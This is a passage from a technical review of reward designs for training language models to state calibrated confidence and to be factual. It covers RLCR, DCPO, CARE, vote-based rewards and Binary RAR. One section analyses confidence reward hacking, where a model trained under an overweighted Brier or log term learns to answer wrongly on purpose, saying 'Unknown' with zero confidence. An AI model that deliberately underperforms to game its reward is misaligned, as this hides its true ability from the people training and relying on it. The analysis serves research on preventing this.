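RLCR greatly improved calibration on the tasks the model trained on and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On unfamiliar tasks, binary training made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it. For the HotpotQA models, calibration error on these tasks rose from 0.40 to 0.46 with binary training and fell to 0.21 with RLCR, which is still large. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could assign high confidence to several contradictory answers to one question.

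The reward accounted for most of the improvement in calibration, and asking the model to analyse its uncertainty contributed less. Adding the analysis to the binary-trained model lowered its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

A stronger baseline was a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the binary-trained model's answers were right. On mathematics, it matched RLCR's calibration error of 0.10 and was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. However, this approach requires training and running a second large model, and RLCR was better calibrated on unfamiliar tasks.

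### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

RLCR's guarantee depends on the weight of the Brier term. If the designer multiplies that term by k, a model that states its true probability p of being correct receives an average reward of p − k · p(1 − p). This is p² when k = 1 and p(2p − 1) when k = 2.

If a model has a 30% chance of getting a question right, giving its best answer with 30% confidence earns 0.09 on average under weight 1 but −0.12 under weight 2. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0 under either weight, so under weight 2 it earns more than the model's best answer. The same is true under weight 2 for every question the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right. When the log score is added to correctness at weight 1, that threshold rises to about 65%.

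Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. They describe a reward scheme by the reward it gives for a right answer, f(c), and for a wrong one, g(c), and call the scheme non-hackable if it meets three conditions.

1. Interpretability: f rises with stated confidence and g falls.
2. Proper scoring: the average reward is highest when c = p.
3. Best effort: the average reward of an honest model rises with p.

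They prove that if a scheme meets the first two conditions, checking the third requires only checking that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one as the stated confidence c approaches 0. RLCR passes because both earn 0. With weight 2, a right answer at confidence 0 earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the scheme fails. The 0/1 reward meets only a weak version of the conditions because it does not depend on the confidence the model states.

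Damani and colleagues tested reward schemes that could be hacked but did not demonstrate hacking. Tan and colleagues found hacking in experiments that mostly used the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepMath-103K is a set of difficult mathematics problems, and HotpotQA-Modified randomly removes two of each question's source paragraphs. The table gives accuracy after training.

| Reward | DeepMath-103K, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
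|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Brier, weight 1 (RLCR) | 51.1% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With Brier, weight 2 | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With log score, weight 1 | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 33.1% | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% |

On DeepMath-103K, both hackable schemes destroyed accuracy at every level of difficulty. On HotpotQA-Modified, the losses were larger on harder questions. Under Brier weight 2, accuracy fell by 16% of its original value on easy questions and by 54% on hard ones, as the theory predicts for a model that stops trying to answer the questions it is least likely to get right. The log score reduced accuracy more, which fits its higher break-even point. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

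Some designers might want a model to answer "Unknown" when it is more likely to be wrong than right. Grading counts "Unknown" as wrong, so a weight of 2 effectively sets a threshold of 0.5, below which the model scores better by abstaining. But designers set this threshold only implicitly, when they choose the weight. The threshold also applies to the model's ability during training, so a model that starts with a 30% chance on a type of problem can learn to answer "Unknown" and stop practising, even if practice might have raised its chance to 60%. Tan and colleagues leave open when abstention is the right behaviour.

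A model doesn't always hack its reward when it has an incentive to. On the hard questions of BigMath, another mathematics set, the model trained with correctness alone scored 32.3%, and adding the Brier score with weight 2 left accuracy almost unchanged at 31.9%. The log score was also safe at a much smaller weight of about 0.19, which lowers the break-even point to roughly 0.5%. Tan and colleagues suggest keeping stated confidences above that level, so that the model never earns more reward by failing on purpose.

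The result for the Brier-log hybrid, in the last row of the table, is harder to explain. The hybrid gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It meets all three conditions, yet accuracy on easy DeepMath-103K questions dropped to 33.1%. The theory identifies which behaviour earns the most reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. One possible reason for the drop is that the hybrid gives a weaker incentive to improve on difficult questions. At p = 0.3, a small rise in p increases an honest model's average reward about 40% less than it does under RLCR. The hybrid's penalty for confident mistakes is also unlimited, which could make training less stable. Tan and colleagues did not test either explanation. Designers should therefore compare accuracy with a correctness-only run even when the reward is provably non-hackable.

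### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

RLCR gives a single reward for a response's answer and confidence together, and basic GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token. Suppose four responses all contain the right answer, three with confidence 0.9 and one with confidence 0.1. Their rewards are 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.19, so the response with confidence 0.1 gets an advantage of −1.73. Training then makes its correct reasoning less likely, although only its confidence was wrong. The group of wrong birthdays has the opposite problem, because training makes the wrong date stated with confidence 0.1 more likely, along with the low confidence.

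Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the two goals conflict more fundamentally. When they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a 0/1 reward, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence on a competition test increased. (They also prove that the 0/1 objective has an optimum with all probability on one correct response, which bears on the loss of variety in a model's answers.)

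Their proof concerns a model that is overconfident but tends to be more confident when it is right. For example, it might give a right answer with confidence 0.9 half the time and a wrong answer with confidence 0.8 the other half. Its accuracy is then 0.5 and its average confidence is 0.85. Raising accuracy means shifting probability to the right answer, which also raises average confidence. Lowering average confidence means shifting probability to the wrong answer, so the gradients of the two goals point in opposing directions.

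The proof is narrower than this suggests, because it holds accuracy fixed while differentiating the calibration loss. If the right answer's probability rises to 0.6 in the example, accuracy becomes 0.6 and average confidence 0.86, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.35 to 0.26. The loss in the proof also depends on average confidence, whereas RLCR scores each response separately. Under RLCR, a right answer never earns less than a wrong one, whatever their confidences. In the example, the right answer earns 0.99 and the wrong one −0.64. Even a real conflict would not contradict Damani and colleagues' theorem, which describes the best final policy and not how training reaches it.

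Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), avoids sharing the reward. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The tokens before the marker receive an advantage computed from 0/1 correctness alone. The confidence tokens receive a separate advantage, computed from the reward

−| c − target |, where target = λ · (group accuracy) + (1 − λ) · (1 if this answer is right, otherwise 0)

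Group accuracy is the share of sampled responses to the same question that are right. It is a steadier estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly than a single response's score of 1 or 0, because its variance is inversely proportional to the size of the group. The other part of the target lets the model learn to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Ma and colleagues compared the methods on five mathematics tests, training Qwen3-8B with each.

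| Method | Average accuracy | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 0/1 reward, confidence stated in text | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate advantages | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The binary-trained model scored 60.4% when it did not have to state a confidence, so DCPO is about as accurate as ordinary training. DCPO beats RLCR mainly on accuracy, since their calibration errors are close. The last row is the best evidence that sharing one advantage does harm. Results on programming tests followed the same pattern. On LiveCodeBench v5, accuracy was 32.0% for the binary reward, 26.7% for RLCR and 31.4% for DCPO.

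These losses under RLCR are larger than the 0.2 points Damani and colleagues reported for mathematics. The two groups used different models and tests. Ma and colleagues' largest drop on a mathematics test, from 40.0% to 32.8%, was on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

Tan and colleagues object that DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper score. It uses the plain distance between the stated confidence and a target, which can favour exaggeration. Suppose group accuracy is 0.7, λ is 0.5 and the model cannot tell which of its answers are right. The target is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones, and the model does best by always stating 0.85. Squaring the distance would make the average target, here 0.7, the best confidence to state. Setting λ = 1 also removes the exaggeration, because the target is then 0.7 for every answer, but it removes any reward for distinguishing right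 answers from wrong ones. In Ma and colleagues' tests, using group accuracy alone kept accuracy at 60.5% but raised the calibration error to 0.209.

### Confidence stuck at a few values

A model's stated confidence can have low calibration error and still not help a reader decide which answers to trust. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time and always states 0.62 has a calibration error of zero. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem in trained models. On one mathematics set, a model trained with a binary reward stated only four different confidence values, and about a third of the accepted answers were wrong whichever value was used as the cut-off. A model trained with RLCR stated a wider range of values, but they were mostly round ones such as 0.8 and 0.9.

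Cross-question Abstention Reward Estimation (CARE) trains directly for coverage at a given risk, which is used as the measure of usefulness. Coverage at 5% risk is the largest share of questions for which a system's answers can be accepted, most confident first, while no more than 5% of the accepted answers are wrong.

1. Pool the answers to several questions, typically 12 questions with 32 answers each.
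2. Sort the pool by stated confidence.
3. For each of seven error tolerances from 0% to 25%, find the cut-off that accepts the most answers within the tolerance.
4. Reward right answers above the cut-off and wrong answers below it, and penalize the reverse. The size of the reward is the squared distance from the cut-off.

In a pool of six answers, the confidences might be 0.95 (right), 0.9 (right), 0.8 (wrong), 0.7 (right), 0.6 (right) and 0.3 (wrong). If no errors are allowed, the cut-off is 0.9, and the wrong answer at 0.8 falls below it and gets a reward of 0.01. If up to 20% of the answers at or above the cut-off may be wrong, the cut-off drops to 0.6, because only one of the top five answers is wrong. The same wrong answer is now above the cut-off and gets −0.04. The reward for a stated confidence therefore depends on how the answer compares with the others in the pool. Two small extra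 rewards encourage the model to use many different confidence values, and the full reward still includes terms for correctness, format and the Brier score.

With Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, CARE reached 42.4% coverage at 5% risk on three mathematics tests and RLCR reached 0.8%, both with 73.1% accuracy. After training on HotpotQA, CARE covered 74.7% of questions on that dataset and RLCR covered 34.7%. On six other tests, CARE covered 23.6% and RLCR 12.3%. The size of the benefit depends on the model. Gemma 4 E2B, a smaller Google model, gained only 0.7 points over RLCR in mathematics, but its coverage on HotpotQA rose from 0% to 58.2%.

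Rodriguez and Rohrbach found that the Brier term was largely unnecessary. Without it, coverage on the mathematics tests fell slightly to 40.3%, while accuracy rose from 73.1% to 73.9%. Removing the coverage rewards and keeping the Brier term cut coverage to 16.3%. This is evidence against using the Brier score to rank answers, but the score can still matter when a user needs to read the stated confidence as a probability. RLCR had lower calibration error than CARE on the tasks it trained on (0.019 against 0.080 for HotpotQA), even after both models' confidences were rescaled with a correction fitted to training examples. On unfamiliar tasks, CARE was equal or better.

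The pool also has to be the right size. When the pool held only the 32 answers to one question, coverage on the mathematics tests was zero at 5% risk, probably because the cut-offs were too noisy. A pool of 10,000 answers did no better, because most of them came from older versions of the policy.

CARE can be hacked in the same way as an overweighted Brier score. A wrong answer at confidence 0 earns a positive reward because it falls below the cut-off. Rodriguez and Rohrbach gave correctness a weight of 0.5 and the coverage rewards a combined weight of 0.1. They warn that carelessly increasing the coverage weight can produce a model that gives terrible answers with confidence 0.

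### Optimising the score directly

When the model chooses from a fixed list, the probabilities it assigns to the options can serve as its confidences, instead of a number written in text. Training can then use a proper score without sampling. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) gives a short identity that connects this approach to reinforcement learning.

Let pₐ be the probability of option a, and let oₐ be 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Sample an option and give it the reward oₐ − pₐ, its correctness minus its own probability. The training gradient is then, on average,

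Σ pₐ · (oₐ − pₐ) · ∇log pₐ = Σ (oₐ − pₐ) · ∇pₐ = −½ · ∇ Σ (pₐ − oₐ)²

As in the gradient of the training loop, pₐ · ∇log pₐ equals ∇pₐ. The sum on the right is the Brier score over all the options. Training with this reward therefore reduces the Brier score, at half the rate of its own gradient. (The pₐ inside the reward counts as a fixed number, so no gradient passes through it.)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to Erlangen, Göttingen and Munich as Noether's birthplace. Reinforcement learning samples one town at a time, with a reward of 0.5 for Erlangen, −0.3 for Göttingen or −0.2 for Munich. Over many samples, this raises Erlangen's probability and lowers the other two. Direct optimisation calculates the combined effect of all three in one step, without sampling noise.

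The direct method requires knowing which option is correct. Antunes and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning is still the right tool when a system observes only the result of its own choice. For example, sending a court letter to one office shows whether that office was right, but if it was wrong, the result doesn't show which office was right. The direct method also needs a list of options short enough to assign each one a probability, which rules out free-form answers. ConfTuner avoids this limit by applying the Brier score only to the confidence levels.

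Training a model directly on a proper score does not guarantee that it will be calibrated on new questions. Antunes and colleagues trained a small model to choose from lists using the log and Brier scores together. On held-out synthetic questions it was right 67.8% of the time, but its average confidence was 86.5%. Rescaling its probabilities with a correction fitted to separate data cut the calibration error from 0.188 to 0.033. The same correction made the model's probabilities worse on public datasets, so a designer would need labelled examples from each new domain to refit it.

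## Scoring consistency with a source, with the model's knowledge and between its answers

Confidence rewards require knowing whether each answer was right, but for many subjects nobody has labelled enough answers. Several consistency scores can be computed without such labels. Researchers use "consistency" for four different comparisons.

| Agreement with | Why it is evidence of truth | When it misleads |
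|---|---|---|
| A given document | A good source is more reliable than a model's memory | The document is wrong, outdated or off the point |
| What the base model knows | Facts that many training texts repeat are usually true | The texts share a misconception, or the model learned the fact badly |
| Answers to rewordings of the prompt | A known fact should not depend on the phrasing | The model holds the same false belief under every phrasing |
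| Other samples for the same prompt | Guesses tend to scatter, while known answers repeat | The model prefers one particular wrong answer |

Disagreement between a model's answers is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of accuracy. If a model gives Noether's birth year as 1882 under one wording of the question and 1885 under another, at least one answer is wrong, but two matching answers may both be wrong. Rewarding agreement can therefore make a model's answers more consistent without making them more accurate.

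### Faithfulness to a document

A response is faithful if the document it draws on supports what it states. Research on summarisation developed rewards for faithfulness before current reasoning models existed. One method uses an entailment classifier, which estimates the probability that one text implies another. The probability that an article implies a summary sentence can be used as a continuous reward, without a reference summary. FEQA, which Durmus, He and Diab published in 2020, generates questions from the summary and checks whether the answers found in the article match those in the summary. These scores suit summaries because readers judge a summary against its article. They are also easy to exploit, since a sentence copied from the article gets a full score even if it is unimportant.

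An answer can be faithful to its source and still be wrong. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The source document correctly states that the book came out in 1949, and the answer gives 1949 as the year he wrote it. According to the paper, he wrote it in 1948.

Their Thinking-supervised Reward Model (TRM) judges each sentence of an answer in three steps. It decides whether the documents support the sentence, reasons about what that implies, and then decides whether the sentence is correct. Annotators labelled 93,322 sentences for both properties, from answers to queries on Tencent's search engine. TRM first learned to imitate these annotations and then trained with GRPO on the reward

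r = c + 0.5 · f

where c scores its verdict on correctness and f its verdict on faithfulness, with an extra reward for catching incorrect sentences. The faithfulness term therefore trains the judge. The policy that writes the answers receives only TRM's correctness score and a second model's preference score, so it earns nothing for being faithful to a misleading source.

The judge is still weak, with an F1 score of 0.345 on incorrect sentences, compared with 0.319 for a reward model trained on correctness labels alone. About 87% of the sentences were correct, so a judge could do well overall by approving everything. Even so, the policy improved when Ma and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4.1 graded its answers to 94 difficult queries, and the number of fully correct answers rose from 48 to 50 with TRM's score alone, 53 with the preference score alone and 59 with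 both. On 100 easier queries from a public Chinese dataset, the number rose from 66 to 84 with TRM's score, 76 with the preference score and 86 with both. Most of the gain on the difficult queries therefore came from combining the two scores.

### Agreement with what the base model knows

A model can also contradict itself less visibly, by stating things it never reliably learned or leaving out things it did. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aims to make the trained policy state as much as possible of what its base model reliably learned, and little else. Nobody can list this knowledge directly, so the paper's method, KLCF, estimates it before training.

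1. Sample eight responses to each question from the base model.
2. Extract the claims from all eight.
3. Check each claim against Wikipedia and label it supported, refuted or undecided.
4. Put the important supported claims on a checklist for that question.
5. Train a small truthfulness model on the supported and refuted claims, so that it can score new claims from 0 to 1 without a search.

During training, a program compares each response with its checklist and counts the items that the response states consistently (C), contradicts (X) or omits (M). The main scores are

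recall = C / (C + X + M)

precision = C / (C + X)

truth = the average truthfulness score of all claims in the response

The best-balanced version of the reward is ¼ · recall + ¼ · precision + ½ · truth, plus smaller terms for general quality, length and format. If a response about Noether states six of ten checklist items correctly, contradicts two and omits two, its recall is 0.60 and its precision is 0.75. If its average truthfulness score is 0.80, the first three terms add up to 0.74.

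A checklist for each question replaces the arbitrary number K in measuring recall, but each checklist contains only what the base model produced in eight attempts.

The checklist depends on Wikipedia as well as the base model, although Li and colleagues describe the reward signals as coming entirely from the model's internal knowledge. A false claim that the base model repeats in all eight responses would be left out of the checklist if Wikipedia refuted it. They also test a reward that relies more purely on internal knowledge, based on the model's own estimate of whether its claims are true. The table compares this reward with KLCF on Qwen2.5-14B, trained directly from the base model. Recall in the table uses K = 32.

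| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 0.532 | 0.473 |
| The model's own estimate of truth | 52.0% | 0.498 | 0.567 |
| KLCF | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 |
| KLCF, checklist terms only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 |
| KLCF, truthfulness term only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 |

When its own estimate was the reward, the model became more precise mainly by saying less. On another test, LongFact, its recall fell from 0.614 to 0.232. On LongWiki, the truthfulness term alone had a similar effect, while the checklist alone kept recall high but did not improve precision. KLCF also raised FActScore from 36.6% to 55.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 40.0% to 59.3% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

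A simpler reward, which combined FActScore with the number of claims, came close to KLCF in some tests. When Li and colleagues used it to train a model already fine-tuned on reasoning examples, the model reached an F1 score of 0.610 on LongWiki, against 0.651 with KLCF, and 0.247 on a harder test called Factory, against 0.242. KLCF's clearer advantage is speed. After a one-time preparation of 20 hours, it scored a response in 2.0 seconds, compared with 10.6 for FActScore when both ran in parallel.

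### Votes, self-certainty and entropy

Agreement among a model's sampled answers can serve as a reward without a source document or labeled data. In 2025, Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which samples a group of answers to a question, takes the most frequent one as the label and gives a reward of 1 to every response that matches it. The reward is binary, but it depends on a graded quantity, the share of samples that agree.

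Two related rewards measure the model's certainty from its token probabilities instead of comparing finished answers. An entropy reward is higher when the model concentrates its probability on few possible next tokens. Self-certainty, which the INTUITOR method uses, measures how far the next-token distribution is from giving every token the same probability. If a model puts 90% on "1885" and 10% on "1882", the entropy is 0.33, compared with 0.69 for an even split. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the entropy at 0.33, so the reward for certainty is the same whether the model puts 90% on the right year or the wrong one.

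Majority voting has the same weakness. Suppose a model gives eight answers for Noether's birth year: "1885" five times, "1882" twice and "1879" once. The majority-vote rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.484. Each "1885" gets an advantage of 0.77, while each "1882", the correct answer, gets −1.29, the same as "1879".

This example follows two updates on the question in isolation. Each update changes an answer's raw score by the answer's share of the group times its advantage, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its raw score. These steps are far larger than real ones. The first update lowers the probability of the right answer from 25% to 14%. A typical second group would contain six answers of "1885" and one each of the others. The advantages become 0.58 for "1885" and −1.73 for the others, and the second update lowers the right answer's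 probability to 8%.

| | "1885" | "1882" (right) | "1879" | Chance that eight samples contain no right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 62.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 10% |
| After one update | 77.9% | 13.9% | 8.2% | 30% |
| After two updates | 87.1% | 8.1% | 4.8% | 51% |

With true labels, the first update would have raised "1882" to 41%. With the vote, the reward rises while accuracy falls, and many groups soon contain no right answer, so even a perfect judge could not pick it from the samples. If the right answer had been the most common one at the start, the same process would have made the model more accurate.

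### How well voting works, and for how long

Training on majority votes has often worked. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compiled published comparisons between training without labels and training on true labels. Majority voting recovered 55% to 100% of the gain from true labels in six settings from two papers, and INTUITOR recovered 76% to 111% in another six settings. TTRL's own figures were 109% and 111%, but its model was trained on the test questions and the comparison model was not, which inflates these figures. All of these tests were in mathematics.

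Longer runs on other models had worse results. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 mathematics or science problems. Majority-vote rewards helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had received extra training on mathematical text. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first, but after 500 steps its performance collapsed as the policy converged on a single output. Self-certainty rewards led to collapse in every setting tested.

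Wilson and colleagues argue that the usual account of voting, which the Noether example follows, is incomplete. In practice, each update adds up the gradients of many prompts and applies the total to one set of weights. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output for that prompt. A wrong vote therefore does little harm by itself, but many wrong votes can do harm if they push the weights in the same direction.

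They tested this by computing gradients from votes and from true labels on the same responses. At the start of training, for prompts where the vote was right, the true-label gradients of different prompts had an average cosine of 0.022, so they pointed slightly the same way. The errors that voting introduced had an average cosine of 0.0004 or less, about what a random reward produces. This small difference matters because aligned vectors add up faster. With a cosine of 0.022, 256 gradients of length 1 add up to a vector of length 41, while 100 unaligned errors of the same length add up to 10. Across five models, the estimated cosine between the expected updates from votes and from true labels was 1, within the margin of error.

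A second experiment tested whether the pattern of reward errors matters apart from their number. Reversing 20% of the true rewards at random did not change the direction of the expected update. Reversing the same share, but choosing the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, reduced the cosine between the expected update and the true update to 0.29. When about 30% were reversed this way, the cosine was slightly negative.

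Training on votes also helped on problems outside the training set. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard mathematics problems. After 20 steps of training on votes, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. It went from right to wrong on three of the other 68. On the full set of 500 problems, training on votes raised the majority answer's accuracy from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true labels raised it to 84.5%.

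### Whether the two results are compatible

Wilson and colleagues show that a single update from votes points in the right direction, and they trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for 26 steps, while Rahman and colleagues followed whole runs of hundreds of steps, over which small errors can accumulate. Between steps 3 and 11 of the voting run, the errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, far below the 0.400 for the true gradients but clearly above the 0.001 for a random reward. The sum of the errors grew slightly faster than it would have if they were unrelated.

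The two studies also differ in how often they repeat prompts. Wilson and colleagues used 256 prompts per step from a pool of 29,000, so 26 steps needed only 6,656 of them. Rahman and colleagues describe batches of 64, so each of 1,024 problems would come up about 31 times in 500 steps. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when training revisits the same prompts until errors on them accumulate, which fits the collapse. Rewarding agreement across rewordings may be risky for the same reason. If a batch contained eight versions of one question and the model answered them all from the same wrong belief, the eight errors would probably be in the same direction.

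Rahman and colleagues also found that wrong labels alone need not ruin training. They replaced true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, and Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. Those labels stayed fixed, whereas labels chosen by vote change with the policy, and each update makes the currently winning answer more likely to win the next vote. This feedback is a plausible cause of the collapse, but it would not show up in any measurement of a single update.

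The failure of self-certainty fits Wilson and colleagues' account more directly. A reward for certainty favours confident responses on every prompt, so its errors share a direction across prompts. At the start of training, the estimated cosine between the self-certainty update and the true update was 0.90 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The results for Llama are harder to reconcile. Wilson and colleagues estimated a cosine of 0.997 between the voting and true-label updates for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, yet Rahman and colleagues saw no improvement from voting on the same model. A good update direction at the start of training is evidently not enough to produce improvement. Rahman and colleagues attribute the failure to reasoning that often did not support the model's correct answers, which they take as a sign of memorisation. A long voting run on fresh prompts would help separate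 the explanations, but neither group ran one.

Both groups worked on mathematics, science or puzzles, where practice on one problem can improve the method used on another. This is less likely with isolated facts. A model that learns when David Hilbert was born does not learn from this when Noether was born, so wrong votes about such facts may be harder to correct through training on the rest of the batch.

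### Fixing the target and discounting weak majorities

One way to break the feedback is to take the vote once, before training, and keep the result as a fixed label. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared this with ordinary TTRL. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.1% on six tests with fixed labels and 42.2% with TTRL. Fixed labels had a larger advantage, 2.2 points, with an 8-billion-parameter model derived from Llama. But when trained on a second dataset, Qwen did slightly worse with fixed labels than with TTRL (41.4% against 41.8%).

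Fixed labels avoid the feedback but become less useful as the policy changes. After 20 training steps, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the policy's responses with the original model's votes. These votes were right on 33% of prompts, compared with 35% for the current policy's votes. However, they produced only 63% of the true-label update, while the current votes produced 98%.

Yu and colleagues' own method, RESTRAIN, keeps the votes current and makes the reward depend less on a single winning answer. They had found that votes with small majorities were much less accurate and that the right answer was often among the minority answers, so RESTRAIN makes three changes.

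- It treats every sampled answer as a possible label and weights the resulting losses by how common the answer is.
- If even the most common answer has too few votes, it sets all rewards to zero and gives every response a negative advantage.
- It scales each prompt's update by how strongly the original model agreed with itself on that prompt.

With the first change, training still makes the right answer in the Noether example less likely, but more slowly. Yu and colleagues use a bell-shaped weighting function, but squaring each answer's share gives simpler numbers. The weights for "1885", "1882" and "1879" are then 0.83, 0.13 and 0.03, and the combined advantage of the right answer is −0.86 instead of −1.29.

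With Qwen3-4B-Base, RESTRAIN averaged 51.0% on the six tests, almost matching the 51.4% from true labels. It recovered about 80% of the gain from true labels on the four mathematics tests. The two science tests brought its average closer to that of true labels, and on one of them it scored 80.9%, compared with 73.7% for true labels. With the Llama-derived model, RESTRAIN averaged 35.8%, compared with 30.6% for TTRL and 39.6% for true labels.

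### A bonus for rare answers

Another remedy rewards the policy for keeping its answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, study a bonus of −c · log(share), where share is the fraction of the group that gives the same answer. They find that the required value of c depends on whether the bonus is added before or after GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

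The reason is clearest near collapse, when seven of eight samples agree and one differs. The vote gives the seven a reward of 1 and the odd one 0. The bonus favours the odd one by c · log 7, or 1.95c. If the bonus is part of the reward, GRPO divides both differences by the same number, so the odd answer comes out ahead when 1.95c exceeds 1, or c exceeds 0.51. If the bonus is added after the division, dividing by the votes' standard deviation of 0.33 has already raised the vote's difference from 1 to 3.02, so the odd answer comes out ahead only when c exceeds 1.55. For a policy that has not yet collapsed, the threshold is somewhat lower, about 1.38 by their calculation.

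Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 mathematics problems, which they chose so that half of the initial votes were wrong. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95% of the samples gave the same answer, and left out problems that were nearly unanimous from the start. After 200 steps without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems had collapsed. With a bonus of c = 0.6, under 2% collapsed in all six runs when the bonus was added before the division, but 62% to 77% collapsed when it was added after. A bonus after the division also worked once c was large enough, with the threshold between 1.2 and 1.8. The coefficient therefore has to be two to three times as large after the division as before it, and one tuned for one position can fail completely in the other.

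The bonus prevented collapse, but single samples were less accurate with it (36.5%) than without it (48.1%). The chance that at least one of 32 samples was right was 71.0% with the bonus and 56.1% without it. When a separate model picked the best of 32 samples, it was right 56.9% of the time with the bonus, 52.6% without it, and 60.3% with samples from the untrained model. On these problems, voting made the pool of answers worse for a later selector, and the bonus only partly offset this.

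The bonus rewards rare answers whether or not they are true. In the Noether group of eight, c = 0.6 gives "1879" a positive advantage of 0.43 and lowers the right answer's advantage to −1.73. Hwang and Hwang prove that, for a single question in isolation, any such term that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities, so it can keep the right answer available but cannot move it ahead of a wrong majority answer.

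### Bringing in outside information

A second model can tell apart answers that the policy's own votes cannot. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, give a response a higher reward when a separate model, usually from a different family, assigns it a higher probability. The reward is continuous and applies to each token, so it also works for open-ended requests, where voting is impossible because no two responses match exactly.

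Gorbett and Shirazi trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and had two judge models compare them with the starting models. The trained models won between 52.5% and 71.4% of the comparisons. In a test with one small Qwen model, the win rate was 70.0% with the best verifier, 63.0% with the model's own untrained copy as the verifier and 55.8% with a verifier that had random weights. Most of the gain therefore depended on what the verifier had learned. Gorbett and Shirazi also report that their method beat an entropy reward on three models, but they write in their limitations section that they did not run such baselines, so this comparison needs confirmation.

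The judges chose the response they preferred, which may still be false. If the verifier shares the policy's error, such as the belief that Noether was born in 1885, it will assign the false answer a high probability and reward it. The policy might also learn to imitate the verifier's style. Gorbett and Shirazi did not see this happen, but they did not test long runs.

True labels avoid the problem of shared errors, and a model may need very few of them. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on eight labelled mathematics problems, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 32.1 percentage points before its training reward levelled off. A run with 2,048 problems was no better at the same step. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 10.8 points from eight problems, but it stopped improving after about 55 steps and needed at least 512 problems to generalise well. These runs didn't use voting, so they don't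 show how well a few labels would stabilise a run that does.

Preparing the model beforehand made the largest difference for Llama. Rahman and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama-3.2-3B-Base on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then trained it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The resulting model improved under majority voting, but a version trained on the same text and then on final solutions without the reasoning did not improve substantially.

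## Choosing between an all-or-nothing and a graded reward

An answer with nineteen true claims and one false one scores 0.95 under factual precision and 0 under an all-or-nothing reward. Chen and colleagues argue that the stricter rule trains better models. Their reward, Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), is 1 if no retrieved document contradicts the response and 0 otherwise. In their experiments, it reduced hallucination more than a graded VeriScore reward did and did less harm to the model's other abilities. It is less clear how much of this difference comes from the all-or-nothing scale, because the two rewards also differ in other ways.

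### How Binary RAR works

Chen and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models, and kept those whose answers contain checkable facts. They used each prompt's answer from the dataset as a Google query, stored up to ten web pages per prompt, and dropped prompts with fewer than three. During training, a program computes the reward in two steps.

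1. Retrieve the eight stored passages that best match the response.
2. Give the prompt, the response and the passages to a verifier, the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B, and ask whether they clearly contradict each other.

The verifier is instructed not to count omissions as errors, nor added information that the passages don't mention. "I don't know" therefore earns 1, and so does an invented detail that the passages don't cover. The verifier reads the whole response in one pass, which made training two to four times as fast as with VeriScore, which checks each claim separately.

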